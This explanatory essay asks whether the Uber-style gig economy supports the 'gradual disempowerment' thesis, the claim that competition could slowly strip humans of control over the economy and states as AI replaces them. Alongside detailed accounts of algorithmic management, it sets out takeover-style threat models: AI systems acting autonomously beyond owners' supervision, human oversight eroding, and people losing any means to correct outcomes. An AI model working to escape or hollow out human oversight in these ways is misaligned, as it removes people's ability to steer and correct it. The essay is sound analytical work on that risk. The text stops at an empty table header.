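# Does the gig economy support the argument that AI will gradually disempower people?

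## What the gradual disempowerment argument claims

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as competition drives many small replacements of people by AI, without a sudden takeover. The term comes from *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues released in January 2025. They published a version under a new title at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. Most earlier writing on catastrophic risk from AI concerned a system that seizes power abruptly, or a person who misuses one. In this account, firms, governments and audiences each choose AI because it is cheaper or better at some task, and together these choices cause people to lose control over society's direction, though nobody intends that result.

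Most of this has not happened yet, so it is hard to check. Ride-hailing and delivery companies are one of the few places to look for early evidence, because they have used software to do much of a supervisor's job since the early 2010s. These companies, such as Uber, Deliveroo and Instacart, are labour platforms, which means they organise paid work by individuals through an app or website.

### Why institutions serve people at all

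Kulveit and colleagues build their case from six claims. The first is that economies, governments and other large social systems are currently "fairly aligned" with human preferences, in the sense that they broadly reward and produce what people want. In a footnote, Kulveit and colleagues say they are not claiming that these systems are just or satisfy people fully. The important part of the first claim is that nothing guarantees this alignment, so it must have causes, and those causes could go away.

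Second, they claim there are two such causes. One is explicit influence, which people exert by voting, choosing what to buy and going on strike. The other is implicit influence, and most of the argument depends on it. Institutions need human labour and thought, so they have to treat people at least well enough to keep getting both. A warehouse that cannot find staff raises its wages even if nobody has campaigned for it. A government that orders the police to clear a square depends on officers who might refuse. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate this kind of influence because they have never seen a society without it.

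David Duvenaud, a co-author and a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, said in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, that liberal democracy owes more to competition than to moral enlightenment. He argued that states that educated their citizens and gave them political power had more productive economies and better armies. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. His reading of two or three centuries of history is contestable, but the gradual disempowerment argument depends only on the more modest claim that dependence on ordinary people has restrained the powerful.

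Explicit and implicit influence overlap. A strike is a deliberate act, but it works because the employer loses money while the staff are out. This gives workers leverage, the power to win concessions because the other side would lose something if they withdrew. An employer with a ready substitute can wait a strike out. Kulveit and colleagues themselves conclude that unions would lose leverage once employers had AI alternatives to their members.

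This is about as close as the January 2025 paper comes to discussing platform work. It does not mention the gig economy in its body or in its appendix, which covers how economic, cultural and political systems influence one another. The comparison with drivers and couriers comes from other people, and the original argument does not depend on it.

### When institutions need people less

The third claim follows from the second. If economies and states rely less on human labour and thought, people lose implicit influence directly. Their explicit influence also weakens, because much of its force came from that reliance. Outcomes can then drift away from what people want without anyone deciding that they should.

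The paper draws a parallel with rentier states, countries whose governments live mainly on income from a natural resource such as oil. A government that depends on taxing its citizens' work has reasons to keep them healthy, educated and employed, and taxpayers can ask for a say in return. A government that lives on oil gets its revenue whether or not it does these things, and a state that drew its income from AI would have similarly weak reasons to listen to its citizens.

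*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the rentier-state analogy to argue that governments should tax AI now, before they lose the incentive to. It cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and describes most of their citizens as living in abject poverty. This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are well-off by world standards. Their citizens receive free healthcare, subsidies and many public-sector jobs, but have little say in who governs them. The comparison is therefore better evidence that people can live comfortably without political influence than that they will end up poor.

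Kulveit and colleagues name four economic pressures that would lead firms to depend less on people, starting with competition. Once an AI system makes faster or better decisions about investment or supply chains, a firm that insists on human approval for each decision is slowed down and loses ground to rivals that drop the requirement. This pressure affects managers' authority as well as routine work, and a manager who dislikes the trend cannot opt out of it alone.

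AI labor can also expand faster than human labor. Training a person takes years and adds one worker, whereas a company can copy a working AI system for the price of the computing power that runs it. An AI system that only just matches a human worker could therefore replace many workers quickly.

The governance gaps the paper describes are differences in how the law treats human and AI labour. Employing people brings minimum wages, safety standards, social-security contributions and income tax. Using AI brings few equivalents, and regulators move more slowly than developers. The difference in cost favours AI even where a person would do the job equally well. A similar pressure exists in platform work, where companies have avoided many of the costs of employment by treating drivers as self-employed, although there the cheaper alternative to an employee is another person.

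Anticipatory disinvestment begins before AI can do the work. If students, employers and governments expect AI to take over an occupation, they have less reason to pay for training in it. Its workers then become less capable than they would have been and AI looks better by comparison, which makes the expectation partly self-fulfilling.

### Why one system would not correct another

Markets and governments already reward some conduct that harms people. A company can profit from pollution, or from an app that keeps its users scrolling for longer than they would like. The fourth claim is that AI systems would pursue such rewards more effectively than people do, and so do more damage. Human staff sometimes limit the harm by stalling or talking to a journalist. Software that does exactly what its owner directs would do neither, so the argument still applies if engineers succeed in making AI obedient.

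The fifth claim is that economic, political and cultural checks can fail together because these systems depend on one another. People ordinarily use one institution to correct another. For example, voters get governments to regulate companies, and public anger influences both. But money also influences policy, policy determines who makes money, and both affect the culture in which people form their opinions of companies and governments. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a plain-language profile of the problem, cites the long history of powerful economic actors influencing governments.

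If AI did most of the work in an economy, the companies that benefit would have more to spend on persuading lawmakers. Lawmakers would rely on those companies for tax revenue and on AI systems for advice. Citizens might still object, but they would form their views in a culture that AI increasingly produces. AI would therefore weaken all of these institutions at the same time, leaving them less able to correct one another.

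Duvenaud told Wiblin that political candidates will promise to keep humans in charge, then find in office that competition with other states leaves them no workable way to do it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore treat regulation that limits AI's role as a stopgap.

He also expects citizens to become more politically active while they lose power, so more activism would be poor evidence of influence. People living on state payments would have no work to withhold, but they would have the time and motive to campaign full-time for larger payments. Governments would then have a reason to restrict protest, and would lose their old reason to tolerate it, that people had to move about freely to work.

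The sixth claim, which is the conclusion, is that if misalignment spreads through these systems together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the extreme case unable to ensure their own survival. The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today, but their share of the economy and their say in it shrink. Under absolute disempowerment, they can no longer reliably get what they need. Duvenaud described how relative disempowerment might become absolute. People could have a long, comfortable period of cheap goods and services, and then, after enough growth, have to compete with machines for something scarce, such as land or power.

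Wiblin asked Duvenaud why the profits would not go to the humans who own the AI. Duvenaud answered that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. He conceded that he had no decisive argument and called this one of the fuzzier parts of the story. He puts the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80%. That figure covers more than gradual disempowerment, because he thinks the most likely outcome is that gradual disempowerment gets partway and people then lose control of AI faster, in a more familiar way.

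### Which parts platform work could test

Some of these claims are about how firms and governments behave under pressure, and others are about a world that does not exist yet. Platform work is relevant to the first group.

The gig economy offers a test of whether competition takes discretion and voice away from workers. Discretion is workers' ability to decide for themselves when to work, which tasks to take, at what price and how to do them. Voice is their ability to question, contest or help set the rules they work under, individually or collectively. The measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose for monitoring the economy, such as labour's share of output, are too broad to capture either. A test on gig platforms has to compare who used to make particular decisions with who makes them now.

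A decline alone would not be enough to support the argument. The paper's mechanism is competition between firms, so the evidence should also show that companies tightened their control because competitors had done so, or because they would otherwise have lost business. A platform that cuts pay in a city where it has no competitors is exercising market power, which is an older problem with existing remedies.

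Platform work can also test the expectation that resistance fails. Drivers have gone on strike and sued companies, and legislators have written rules about drivers' pay and employment status. If the fifth claim holds at this small scale, companies should have been able to use their money and usefulness to weaken or get around those rules.

The results will be hard to interpret because platforms still need drivers. If enough drivers log off, customers wait and the company loses fares, so drivers as a group have kept what the paper calls implicit influence. A victory for them would therefore fit the argument, since the company's need for drivers would have protected them. A defeat would be harder to explain. Drivers would have lost discretion and voice to software while their labour was still indispensable, which a theory that ties influence to need does not obviously predict. The cause might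 instead be that a company can easily replace any single driver even when it cannot do without drivers altogether.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, describes an intermediate stage roughly like this. People will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone, and such teams could win on efficiency while producing work that fits human values less well. Platform work is a lopsided version of this arrangement, in which software makes many of the decisions and a person does the driving.

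The gig economy does not yet provide evidence of what happens once institutions stop needing people. Driverless cars will create a local version of that situation for one occupation, but the displaced drivers would still be voters, taxpayers and possible recruits for other employers. The rentier-state mechanism requires governments to stop depending on citizens' work in general, which requires AI to keep improving across many kinds of work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, finds that all of them assume this continued improvement.

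*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes between people losing meaningful influence and people permanently losing every realistic means of regaining it. Delegation alone meets neither condition, since people often hand over decisions while keeping the power to change the rules. The history of gig platforms since the early 2010s can show whether drivers lost control over their work and whether courts, legislators or labour shortages restored some of it, but it cannot show that a loss is permanent. A law that restored drivers' rights would not refute the long-run claim either, because it would have passed while companies still needed drivers and governments still needed taxpayers.

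## How labour platforms assign, price and discipline work

Labour platforms rely on algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, price, monitor, rate or discipline work, alongside or instead of a human supervisor. *Working with Machines* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term in a study of Uber and Lyft drivers. The software can be as simple as a fixed rule that suspends any driver whose rating drops below a set number, as Wu points out in *The New Architecture of Control*. Companies use machine learning when they need predictions, for instance of traffic or demand.

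Uber is the best-documented platform. The driver, the software, the company's staff and the passenger all make decisions on an Uber trip, and who decides what varies by city and has changed over time.

### Getting a trip

Uber drivers choose when to log on. According to Law Gazette's report of the British case over their employment status, they were free to work as much or as little as they wanted, to wait anywhere in their licensed area and to drive for a direct competitor. To check who is driving, the app occasionally asks for a selfie, which software compares with the photo on the account.

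When a passenger requests a ride, software chooses which driver to offer it to. Uber's software at first picked the closest available driver. It now considers nearby drivers and passengers in batches and pairs them to shorten the average wait. Suppose one driver is two minutes from passenger A and three from passenger B, and a second is four minutes from A and ten from B. If the first driver goes to A, who is closer, B waits ten minutes. Sending the first driver to B and the second to A cuts the average wait from six minutes to three and a half.

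Drivers can benefit from this too. Uber's *Algorithmic Transparency Report 2025* (2025), the company's account of its software in Europe, cites research by an Uber scientist and two economists on always giving the trip to the nearest driver. When cars are scarce, some drivers then spend so long travelling to distant pickups that they earn less and log off, which makes the shortage worse. But drivers cannot see the other possible pairings, so when a nearby passenger goes to someone else, they cannot check whether the decision made sense.

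### Accepting without knowing

The driver has only seconds to accept or decline a trip. In the period the British case covered, the app showed the passenger's first name and rating and gave the driver ten seconds to respond before it offered the trip to the next closest car, according to the judgment on The National Archives' website.

Rosenblat and Stark (2016), in *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, found a similar arrangement in the United States, where drivers had about 15 seconds to respond to a ride request and saw neither the destination nor the fare. From December 2014 to September 2015, they followed five online forums for Uber drivers, collected about 1,350 items, including posts and drivers' emails with the company's support staff, and interviewed seven drivers at length. They acknowledge that people who post on such forums may have stronger opinions or more problems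 than other drivers, so the study cannot show how common a complaint was. It is better evidence of how the app worked, because the same features could affect anyone who used it.

One study's main finding was that Uber controlled drivers largely by knowing things they did not. A driver in Raleigh, North Carolina, said he might travel 15 minutes to pick someone up and then take them half a mile. On the $5 minimum fare in Savannah, Georgia, Uber took a $1 fee and at least 20% of the rest, leaving the driver at most $3.20 before fuel.

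Drivers who could not tell bad trips from good ones could protect themselves only by declining many requests, but Uber required them to accept a high share, such as 80% or 90%. It also limited cancellations, to 5% in San Francisco, for example. In Britain, the app logged drivers off for ten minutes if they declined or cancelled too many trips, according to the UK Supreme Court's summary of its ruling.

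Hiding the destination until pickup also had a respectable purpose, which was to make it harder for drivers to choose passengers by who they are and where they are going. Chicago Booth's *How Does Work Change When Your Supervisor Is an App?* notes that cab drivers have long been notorious for this.

In most European cities, Uber now shows drivers the pickup and drop-off locations, estimated time and pay when it offers them a trip, and it says that declining does not restrict later access to the platform. In 2021 it began showing drivers in Warsaw the start and end postcodes and their estimated earnings, while drivers in Kraków saw no change. The percentage of requests that ended in a completed trip then fell significantly in Warsaw compared with Kraków, though Uber does not say by how much. Uber uses this result to argue that trip details work best alongside pay that adjusts to make unpopular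 trips worth taking. The result also supports Rosenblat and Stark, because it suggests that drivers had been completing trips they would have turned down if they had known more.

In some places drivers have had to earn this information. Uber's *Upcoming changes to the driver app* (2021) describes a California rule that limited trip details to drivers who had accepted five of their last ten requests. In Australia and New Zealand, Uber offered to show the duration and direction of trips to drivers who had reached a high tier of its rewards scheme and accepted at least 85% of requests.

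### Setting the pay

When Rosenblat and Stark did their research, Uber calculated fares from time and distance, took a commission of roughly 20–30% and could change the rates without drivers' agreement. In many cities it has since introduced upfront fares, where the app shows the driver a single sum for each trip, which the driver can refuse but not negotiate. Uber's *Upfront Fares, explained* lists what goes into that sum, including the trip's expected length, demand at both ends and the chance of another passenger soon afterwards.

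For about a year, drivers in California could propose a price by setting a multiplier on the standard fare. Uber withdrew the feature in 2021. It reported that, over the previous few months, 80% of passengers matched with a driver who charged above the standard fare had declined and not requested another Uber ride. If the figure is right, letting drivers set prices lost Uber business, which is the kind of competitive pressure Kulveit and colleagues describe. But the figure is Uber's own, and Uber had also stopped showing passengers a firm price in advance, a change it blamed for a substantial fall in requests.

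The passenger pays Uber, which passes on the driver's share. The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022) describes an airport trip that cost the passenger $22. The driver got $6, Uber took $9, and the rest went to airport fees and sales tax. Uber told The Markup that this driver's trips were not necessarily typical.

Drivers and Uber disagree about whether Uber's software treats individual drivers differently. Uber says its fares are not personalised, and that it does not set them using a driver's race, gender, type of phone or battery life. This leaves open whether it uses a driver's record, such as how low a fare they have accepted before. Worker Info Exchange, a British group that campaigns for workers' data rights, claims in Computer Weekly's *Uber CEO admits pricing algorithm uses behavioural patterns* that Uber has admitted to personalising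 both pay and the allocation of trips.

### Steering drivers without giving orders

Uber drivers choose their own hours, so Uber uses surge pricing to draw them to where passengers want cars. It raises fares in an area when requests outnumber available drivers, and the app marks the area on a map. Rosenblat and Stark found that drivers could not rely on these higher fares. The passenger's location determined the rate, so a driver could head for an area paying 3.5 times the normal fare and get a request from a neighbouring area at 1.5 times. If many drivers arrived at once, the surge disappeared. Forum members advised newcomers not to chase surges. Holding out for a surge was also risky, since Uber warned one driver that further complaints about cancelling trips for this reason could lead to deactivation.

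Uber also offered some drivers a guaranteed hourly income. To qualify, they typically had to accept 90% of requests, complete a trip every hour, stay online for at least 50 minutes of each hour and keep a high rating. A driver who met these conditions was working something close to a shift, although Uber described it as opting in. Drivers can also earn bonuses for completing a target number of trips or working at particular times and places. When drivers tried to log off, Uber might show them a message saying that demand was very high and asking if they were sure.

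### Watching, rating and removing drivers

Drivers have some say over the route, but the passenger can watch it on a map and complain. One Texas driver told Rosenblat and Stark that Uber cut his pay for a trip roughly in half after a passenger called his route inefficient. Uber gave the money back after he sent dashcam footage of the passenger directing him turn by turn. Upfront fares have loosened this control a little. Uber says drivers in California typically earn the fare they saw in advance even if they take a shorter route.

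After the trip, the passenger rates the driver from one to five stars. Uber averages a driver's last 500 ratings and sets a minimum for each city, which was around 4.6 in 2015. A driver who got four stars from every passenger would fall below the minimum, and many passengers did not know this. Rosenblat and Stark compare passengers to middle managers because their ratings help determine which drivers keep working. To keep their ratings up, drivers handed out bottled water and tried to guess which passengers wanted to chat.

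Uber's *Driver Access to the Platform* (2023), a presentation to Minnesota officials, describes how the company handled low driver ratings. In Minneapolis–St Paul, where the minimum was 4.5, Uber first warned drivers with low ratings. If their rating fell below the minimum, Uber suspended them until they had completed a course, then gave them several trips to improve. Drivers whose ratings stayed too low faced permanent deactivation, the closure of their account. Uber had recently begun to exclude low ratings that passengers gave because of the price, traffic or a bad map.

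Software also checks for fraud. If a car's location signal jumps across a city in a way that driving could not explain, the software flags the driver for possibly faking it, and staff decide whether to restrict the account. Uber told the Minnesota officials that the "vast majority" of decisions about access involve human review, which implies that some do not. It also said that low acceptance rates and high cancellation rates do not lead to deactivation. In India, however, Uber warns drivers that an unusually high cancellation rate can cause them to lose access.

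Drivers can usually appeal a deactivation. Under Uber's *Colorado Deactivation and Suspension Policy* (2025), they have 30 days to appeal, and Uber promises an answer within 14 days in most cases. It is harder to establish how often appeals succeed. A Minnesota non-profit had submitted 51 cases by September 2023, and Uber had reinstated about 12% of those drivers. Wu cites a Human Rights Watch report in which nearly half of the workers who had been deactivated were later cleared. Neither figure is a general error rate, and the Minnesota one covers only cases that a support group took up, which may have been the hard ones.

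### Compared with taxis and shift work

Whether drivers lost discretion depends on which earlier job we compare theirs with. Many American taxi drivers leased a cab by the shift or the week for a fixed fee and kept the fares. Like platform drivers, they did not set prices, since local regulators usually did, but they worked to a published rate. They could look for passengers on the street or take jobs from a radio dispatcher, and nobody tracked their route.

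Some of that freedom came at the passenger's expense. One Uber driver interviewed by Rosenblat and Stark approved of the company's route records because she thought taxi drivers had always taken people the long way round. Leasing a taxi also pushed drivers into long hours, because they owed the fee however slow the day was. An Uber driver can stop after one trip but has to provide the car.

Uber's main attraction for drivers is that they choose their hours. In a 2015 survey that Uber commissioned, 85% agreed that flexibility was a major reason for driving. In a shop or warehouse, a shift manager decides when people work, but the employer pays them for quiet hours as well as busy ones. Uber drivers generally aren't paid while they wait for work. In *Selling the self*, Cameron, Conzon and Lam argue that workers may feel they have flexible hours while depending on the platform and on when it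 has work for them. Someone who drives for a little extra money can ignore a quiet day or a bonus target more easily than someone who needs the money for rent.

### The driver's discretion and the supervisor's

Discussions of app-based work often fail to distinguish workers' loss of discretion from supervisors'. Employers were taking decisions away from workers long before they had software. Frederick Winslow Taylor, whose 1911 book set out what he called scientific management, wanted rules that would "replace the judgment of the individual workman", as Chicago Booth recounts. But Taylor gave the decisions to human managers.

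Front-line managers lost decision-making power on Uber too. A taxi dispatcher could save a good job for a driver who'd had a bad week, and a shift manager could excuse a worker who was late because their child was ill. Rosenblat and Stark found nobody at Uber with the authority of a foreman. Drivers couldn't negotiate terms through support staff, who often replied with template emails. Drivers called these staff "Uber's robots", and some typed "escalate to manager", hoping to reach someone with more authority.

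Drivers and supervisors can gain or lose discretion independently. Drivers can make better choices when Uber shows them the destination, but this does not bring back a supervisor who can make exceptions. Having staff review a deactivation gives a person some say over the outcome again, but the driver's choices on the next trip stay the same.

The supervisor's loss of authority is the closer match for gradual disempowerment, because a supervisor can restrain the company slightly by ignoring an unfair rule, while software simply applies it. But supervisors can also play favourites and discriminate, and Uber argues that software makes arbitrary decisions less likely. People also still hold some of the authority that supervisors lost. Passengers now do much of the assessing, and Uber's executives and engineers still choose the software's goals, so a smaller group of people inside the company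 controls how drivers work.

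## Three readings of the gig-economy evidence

People who agree on how Uber's software offers trips, sets pay and suspends drivers can still disagree about whether it supports the gradual disempowerment argument. One reading is that Uber is an early case of competition taking away people's discretion and influence. A second is that people resist such losses and limit them, as they did through strikes, lawsuits and new laws. A third is that platforms depend on human drivers, so they are weak evidence about a world that does not depend on people.

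We can call these the erosion, resistance and mismatch readings. Each combines writing about gig work with writing about AI, and the link between the two is usually an inference. The philosophers who developed the idea of algorithmic domination wrote about drivers and couriers, and did not claim that humanity was losing control to AI. Kulveit and colleagues wrote about AI but did not discuss gig platforms, and neither did Petr Jedlička, the critic whose work best supports the resistance reading.

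### Erosion: competition takes control away from workers

According to the erosion reading, competition pushes companies to let software make decisions that workers and supervisors used to make, and workers cannot control how companies then use that software on them. On this reading, laws meant to restore human control also cost companies money, so companies have a reason to get around them. If all this is true, gig work is a small, early case of gradual disempowerment, and other workers can expect similar treatment as AI improves.

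The claim about workers' lack of control has the most developed argument behind it. In *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy*, Muldoon and Raekstad (2022) write directly about ride-hailing and food delivery. They draw on republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy that defines freedom as not being subject to anyone's uncontrolled power. On their definition, B dominates A exactly when B can interfere in A's choices and A has no control over that interference. The interference can be as mild as attaching a penalty to one of A's options. For example, an Uber driver whose guaranteed hourly income depended on accepting 90% of requests could still decline a trip, but declining too many meant losing the guarantee.

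Algorithmic domination is domination in which an algorithm directly determines, wholly or partly, how the power operates. "Directly" means that instructions can reach the worker without a person first interpreting them or making a decision, even if staff oversee the system. Muldoon and Raekstad hold owners and managers responsible, not the software, because these people chose to introduce it and keep it running.

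Managers have long controlled what workers know, which tasks they do and how the company judges them. Muldoon and Raekstad argue that software increases all of these powers. The app collects data on every part of the job, while workers swap guesses in WhatsApp groups about where and when to log on. An algorithm that sets pay for each trip can change which jobs are worth taking more often than a human manager could intervene. Workers have less control and face harsher treatment because they can hardly contest their ratings and there are few managers to soften an order.

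Domination depends on what a company could do to its workers, so higher pay does not end it. Neither does a company's pledge to behave better, which Muldoon and Raekstad regard as a promise about how it will use its power. If their argument is right, a pay rise is not evidence that domination has lessened, but drivers gaining a real say over how the software works would be.

Other republicans, including Philip Pettit and Robert S. Taylor, disagree. They argue that workers can have considerable control if, for example, markets are open and competitive or there is a basic income. A driver who can easily switch to a better app can punish a bad one by leaving. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether drivers have better alternatives. Capasso applies republican ideas to AI-mediated work more generally, using the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit (leaving) and voice (trying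 to change things from inside).

The gradual disempowerment argument depends on competition between companies, which Muldoon and Raekstad say less about. They come closest in discussing platform co-operatives, which workers own and run. CoopCycle, a European federation of delivery co-operatives, has built its own dispatch software, and its members can decide together what it should prioritise. Critics argue that ordinary companies will undercut co-operatives by paying workers less, until the co-operatives close or copy their rivals. Muldoon and Raekstad think this is a reason for caution but not a decisive objection. Christiaens (2024) likewise thinks co-operatives could give workers more autonomy but face serious challenges as an alternative to the usual platforms. If well-run co-operatives kept failing because they gave workers more control, that would be strong evidence for the erosion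 reading.

The claim about laws comes from Kulveit and colleagues, and applying it to gig work is an inference. They consider rules that would require human oversight of critical decisions, limit what AI systems can own, and tax the revenue those systems generate. Such rules usually reduce economic value, and the more they reduce it, the stronger the incentive to get around them. A country that adopted them on its own might also fall behind, which would leave the strongest economies in places where people had the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect these rules to be mostly stopgaps that could give people time to develop more robust solutions.

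This implies that rules that cost platforms little should last longer than expensive ones. Suppose a city requires a person to review every deactivation, which costs a company $1 million a year, and sets a pay floor that costs it $100 million. The company could spend far more on lawyers, lobbying or a new pay formula to escape the pay floor than to escape the review rule, and still save money. The review rule might survive because it changes so little. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that human oversight would achieve much anyway if the overseers do not understand the decisions and expect to lose their jobs for slowing things down.

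But a law can still constrain companies that have reason to evade it, as taxes and minimum wages do. The philosophers are also less pessimistic than the erosion reading requires. Muldoon and Raekstad deny that workplace software leads inevitably to total control, since people could redesign it for other purposes. Hickson (2023), in *Freedom, domination and the gig economy*, argues that the language of individual freedom obscures threats to gig workers' liberty. He wants to rebuild their rights and protections, which suggests he thinks such protections can work.

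People who hold the erosion reading can respond to examples of drivers' victories by arguing that winning higher pay through a strike does not end domination if the company keeps sole control of the software. They can also argue that platforms' dependence on people supports their reading, because if drivers lost control while companies needed them, workers whom nobody needs should expect to do worse.

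### Resistance: people push back and limit the trend

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička, of the Institute of Philosophy at the Czech Academy of Sciences, mainly criticizes gradual scenarios for including only positive feedback, in which one change reinforces the next. For example, companies spend their profits from AI on lobbying for more of it. He says these scenarios leave out negative feedback, in which a change provokes a reaction that slows or reverses it.

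He argues that people interpret a new technology, form groups around their interpretations and then act. Because countries differ in their laws, economies and political traditions, the same technology can lead to different results. He concludes that AI is likely to produce several diverging paths, some with serious conflict, and that a smooth slide into disempowerment is unlikely. On the resistance reading, platforms are an early example of this process. Companies introduced controls, drivers objected, and courts and legislators became involved.

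Jedlička's own examples come from outside the gig economy. They include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, when people destroyed threshing machines. He admits that the direct effects of these revolts were often short-lived. His recent examples include the American screenwriters who contested the use of AI in 2023. He thinks many of the workers AI threatens may be better placed to organise than earlier ones because they are highly skilled professionals. If he is right, gig work is a hard test for the resistance reading, since drivers work alone and companies can easily replace any one of them. Success among drivers would then be a good sign for other workers, and failure would be weaker evidence against the theory.

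People's beliefs about a technology can matter as much as what it does. Jedlička argues that when companies lay people off, whom the public blames matters more than whether AI caused the layoffs. Drivers cannot see how an algorithm sets their pay, so shared suspicion could unite them even if some of what they suspect is wrong.

Others may then organise on the opposite side, which Jedlička calls countermobilisation. He imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" who depend on AI for their jobs and businesses and defend it against people it has harmed. On platforms, a similar alliance might include the company, customers who want cheap rides and drivers who fear that a new law would end their flexible hours. An increase in political activity therefore does not by itself support the resistance reading, because the company's side may win.

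Differences between countries are easier to check. Kulveit and colleagues describe disempowerment that would be "global and permanent", whereas Jedlička expects outcomes to vary with countries' institutions. He suggests that the European Union's tradition of employment protection may help it absorb job losses, while China's government can control both the use of AI and public discussion of it. The United States has relied more on voluntary measures. If Jedlička is right, the same platform should treat workers differently in different countries, and the differences should last.

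Some writers on gig work also describe platforms' power as contested by workers and companies. Van Doorn (2024), in *The contingencies of platform power and risk management in the gig economy*, describes this power as contingent and negotiated over time. Adams, in *Algorithmic Management*, treats management by software as a response to existing conflicts, and says that most of the literature neglects those conflicts because it concentrates on how the software affects workers. Adams's argument supports the resistance reading but also complicates it, because if companies adopt such software partly to deal with conflict, more conflict could lead to tighter control.

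Jedlička's complaint is also a little unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether governments could correct the economy, and argue that the correction can backfire. If AI replaced most work and the state supported everyone, people would lose economic power over the state while becoming more dependent on it, so the problem would move from the economy to politics. Drivers could face a milder version of this if they came to depend on a legislature's goodwill instead of a company's. But the same is true of every employment law, and legislators at least have to win elections. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that voters have much less influence once a government no longer relies on their work and taxes.

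Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual disempowerment scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted it, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order, perhaps permanently. He mainly argues that the path will be rougher than Kulveit and colleagues expect, which is compatible with a bad ending. The resistance reading is the stronger claim that resistance limits the loss of control. Supporting it requires evidence that drivers got something back and kept it, as well as evidence that they fought.

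Supporters of this reading can best answer the stopgap claim by arguing that resistance can continue after one law. If a company finds a way around a pay rule, drivers can campaign against the workaround, and regulators can learn from the first attempt. Supporters can answer the objection that platforms depend on people by arguing that labour is only one source of pressure, since voters, judges and customers can restrain a company that does not employ them.

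### Mismatch: platforms still depend on people

According to the mismatch reading, platforms' treatment of gig workers cannot show how companies and governments would behave if they needed hardly anyone. The gradual disempowerment argument is about what happens when institutions can do without human labour and thought. Platforms can do without a human dispatcher, but they still need someone to drive the car or carry the food.

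This follows from Kulveit and colleagues' premises, though they do not apply those premises to gig work. Mowshowitz likewise expects those in power to stop restraining themselves once AI can do people's work. If he is right, evidence from before then may be a poor guide to what happens afterward.

Muldoon and Raekstad provide some support from research on gig work. They describe algorithmic domination as an extension of powers that bosses already had, still held by owners and managers. They also discuss a fictitious legislator who sets up machines to dominate people and then dies. Their definition of algorithmic domination covers this case because the machines keep ruling people by algorithm after the legislator's death. But they leave open whether a system with no person behind it can dominate anyone. Kulveit and colleagues worry about something closer to the legislator's machines than to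 Uber, whose executives can still change the software.

The mismatch reading weakens the evidence from drivers' victories as well as from their defeats. Suppose 10,000 drivers log off on a Friday night and a company agrees to change its pay formula because it is losing fares. The protest worked because the company needed the drivers, so it would achieve nothing against a company with driverless cars. Similarly, a court ruling that drivers are employees can entitle them to a minimum wage for the work they do, but it does not oblige the company to keep using human drivers.

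Drivers' defeats may be easier to generalise from. A platform with far more drivers than it needs can replace any of them almost at once, and employers with cheap AI workers would be in a similar position. Drivers on such a platform may therefore face some of what other workers would face later. The comparison is imperfect because surplus drivers can join a strike, while surplus copies of an AI system presumably would not. Still, the evidence is probably most relevant where drivers are plentiful.

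The mismatch reading also goes too far if it dismisses platforms altogether, since evidence from them can still be used to test the claims about how companies behave while they depend on people. A supporter can accept this and still insist that nobody should extend the results, good or bad, to a time when companies no longer need people.

### Whether owning capital could replace earning wages

Both the erosion and mismatch readings assume that people lose economic influence when nobody needs their work. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, challenges this. It accepts that human wages will disappear, but argues that some people will still own capital, such as company shares, which AI could invest for them. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the humans who own capital. If they do, competition between easily copied systems might push their pay down to the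 cost of the computing power they run on, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could also tax any surplus and give the money to people.

The critic concedes that this would concentrate economic power among the small fraction of people who own significant capital, and objects only to the claim that everyone would lose power. The critic guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Another point in the notes supports the resistance reading: people have time to understand a gradual problem and respond to it, whereas a coup might be over before they could.

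Kulveit replied that it would be hard to own a representative share of an economy that was changing radically, because investors could miss the companies that came to matter. The state also has to enforce property rights and redistribution, so people would depend on it more. And someone can receive income in name without having much say over it. He gave the example of Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Centuries ago, the monarch had a lot of control over customs duties and could spend the proceeds, but today's king has little control over the taxes that officials collect in his name.

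The critic asked why people would depend on the state more than they do now, since wages also rely on it. A commenter answering on Kulveit's behalf said that someone who loses their savings can still work, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. This is a good answer because a worker, unlike someone living on dividends, has something to fall back on that nobody can confiscate in a single act. Another commenter objected to the example of the monarchy, pointing out that British kings lost their power through rebellion and the threat of it. That history looks more like the conflict Jedlička expects than a quiet loss of control.

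Mowshowitz disputes the assumption that people will control all the AI systems they own. He expects many owners to let their systems act autonomously because this is more efficient, and he expects owners who insist on staying in charge to lose out. The critic answers that an owner could let an AI system make as much money as possible without supervision and still keep the proceeds, provided the system served the owner's interests.

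The dispute makes less difference to most drivers than it may seem to, because both sides expect people without much capital to lose influence unless governments intervene. They disagree mainly about whether the owners of capital will lose influence too. Many drivers own their car, which is capital, but owning it has not given them control over which trips they receive or how much they earn. The dispute matters more for interpreting the evidence. If platforms have moved power from drivers to executives and shareholders, that supports the critic's prediction of concentrated human power at least as well as it supports the claim that humans in general lose control.

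### What each reading predicts

The predictions below are inferences, since the sources for these readings contain no forecasts about gig platforms. Some results would fit more than one reading. For example, a pay rise during a driver shortage would fit all three, so it matters more whether the rise lasts after the shortage ends.

| Point in dispute | Erosion | Resistance | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
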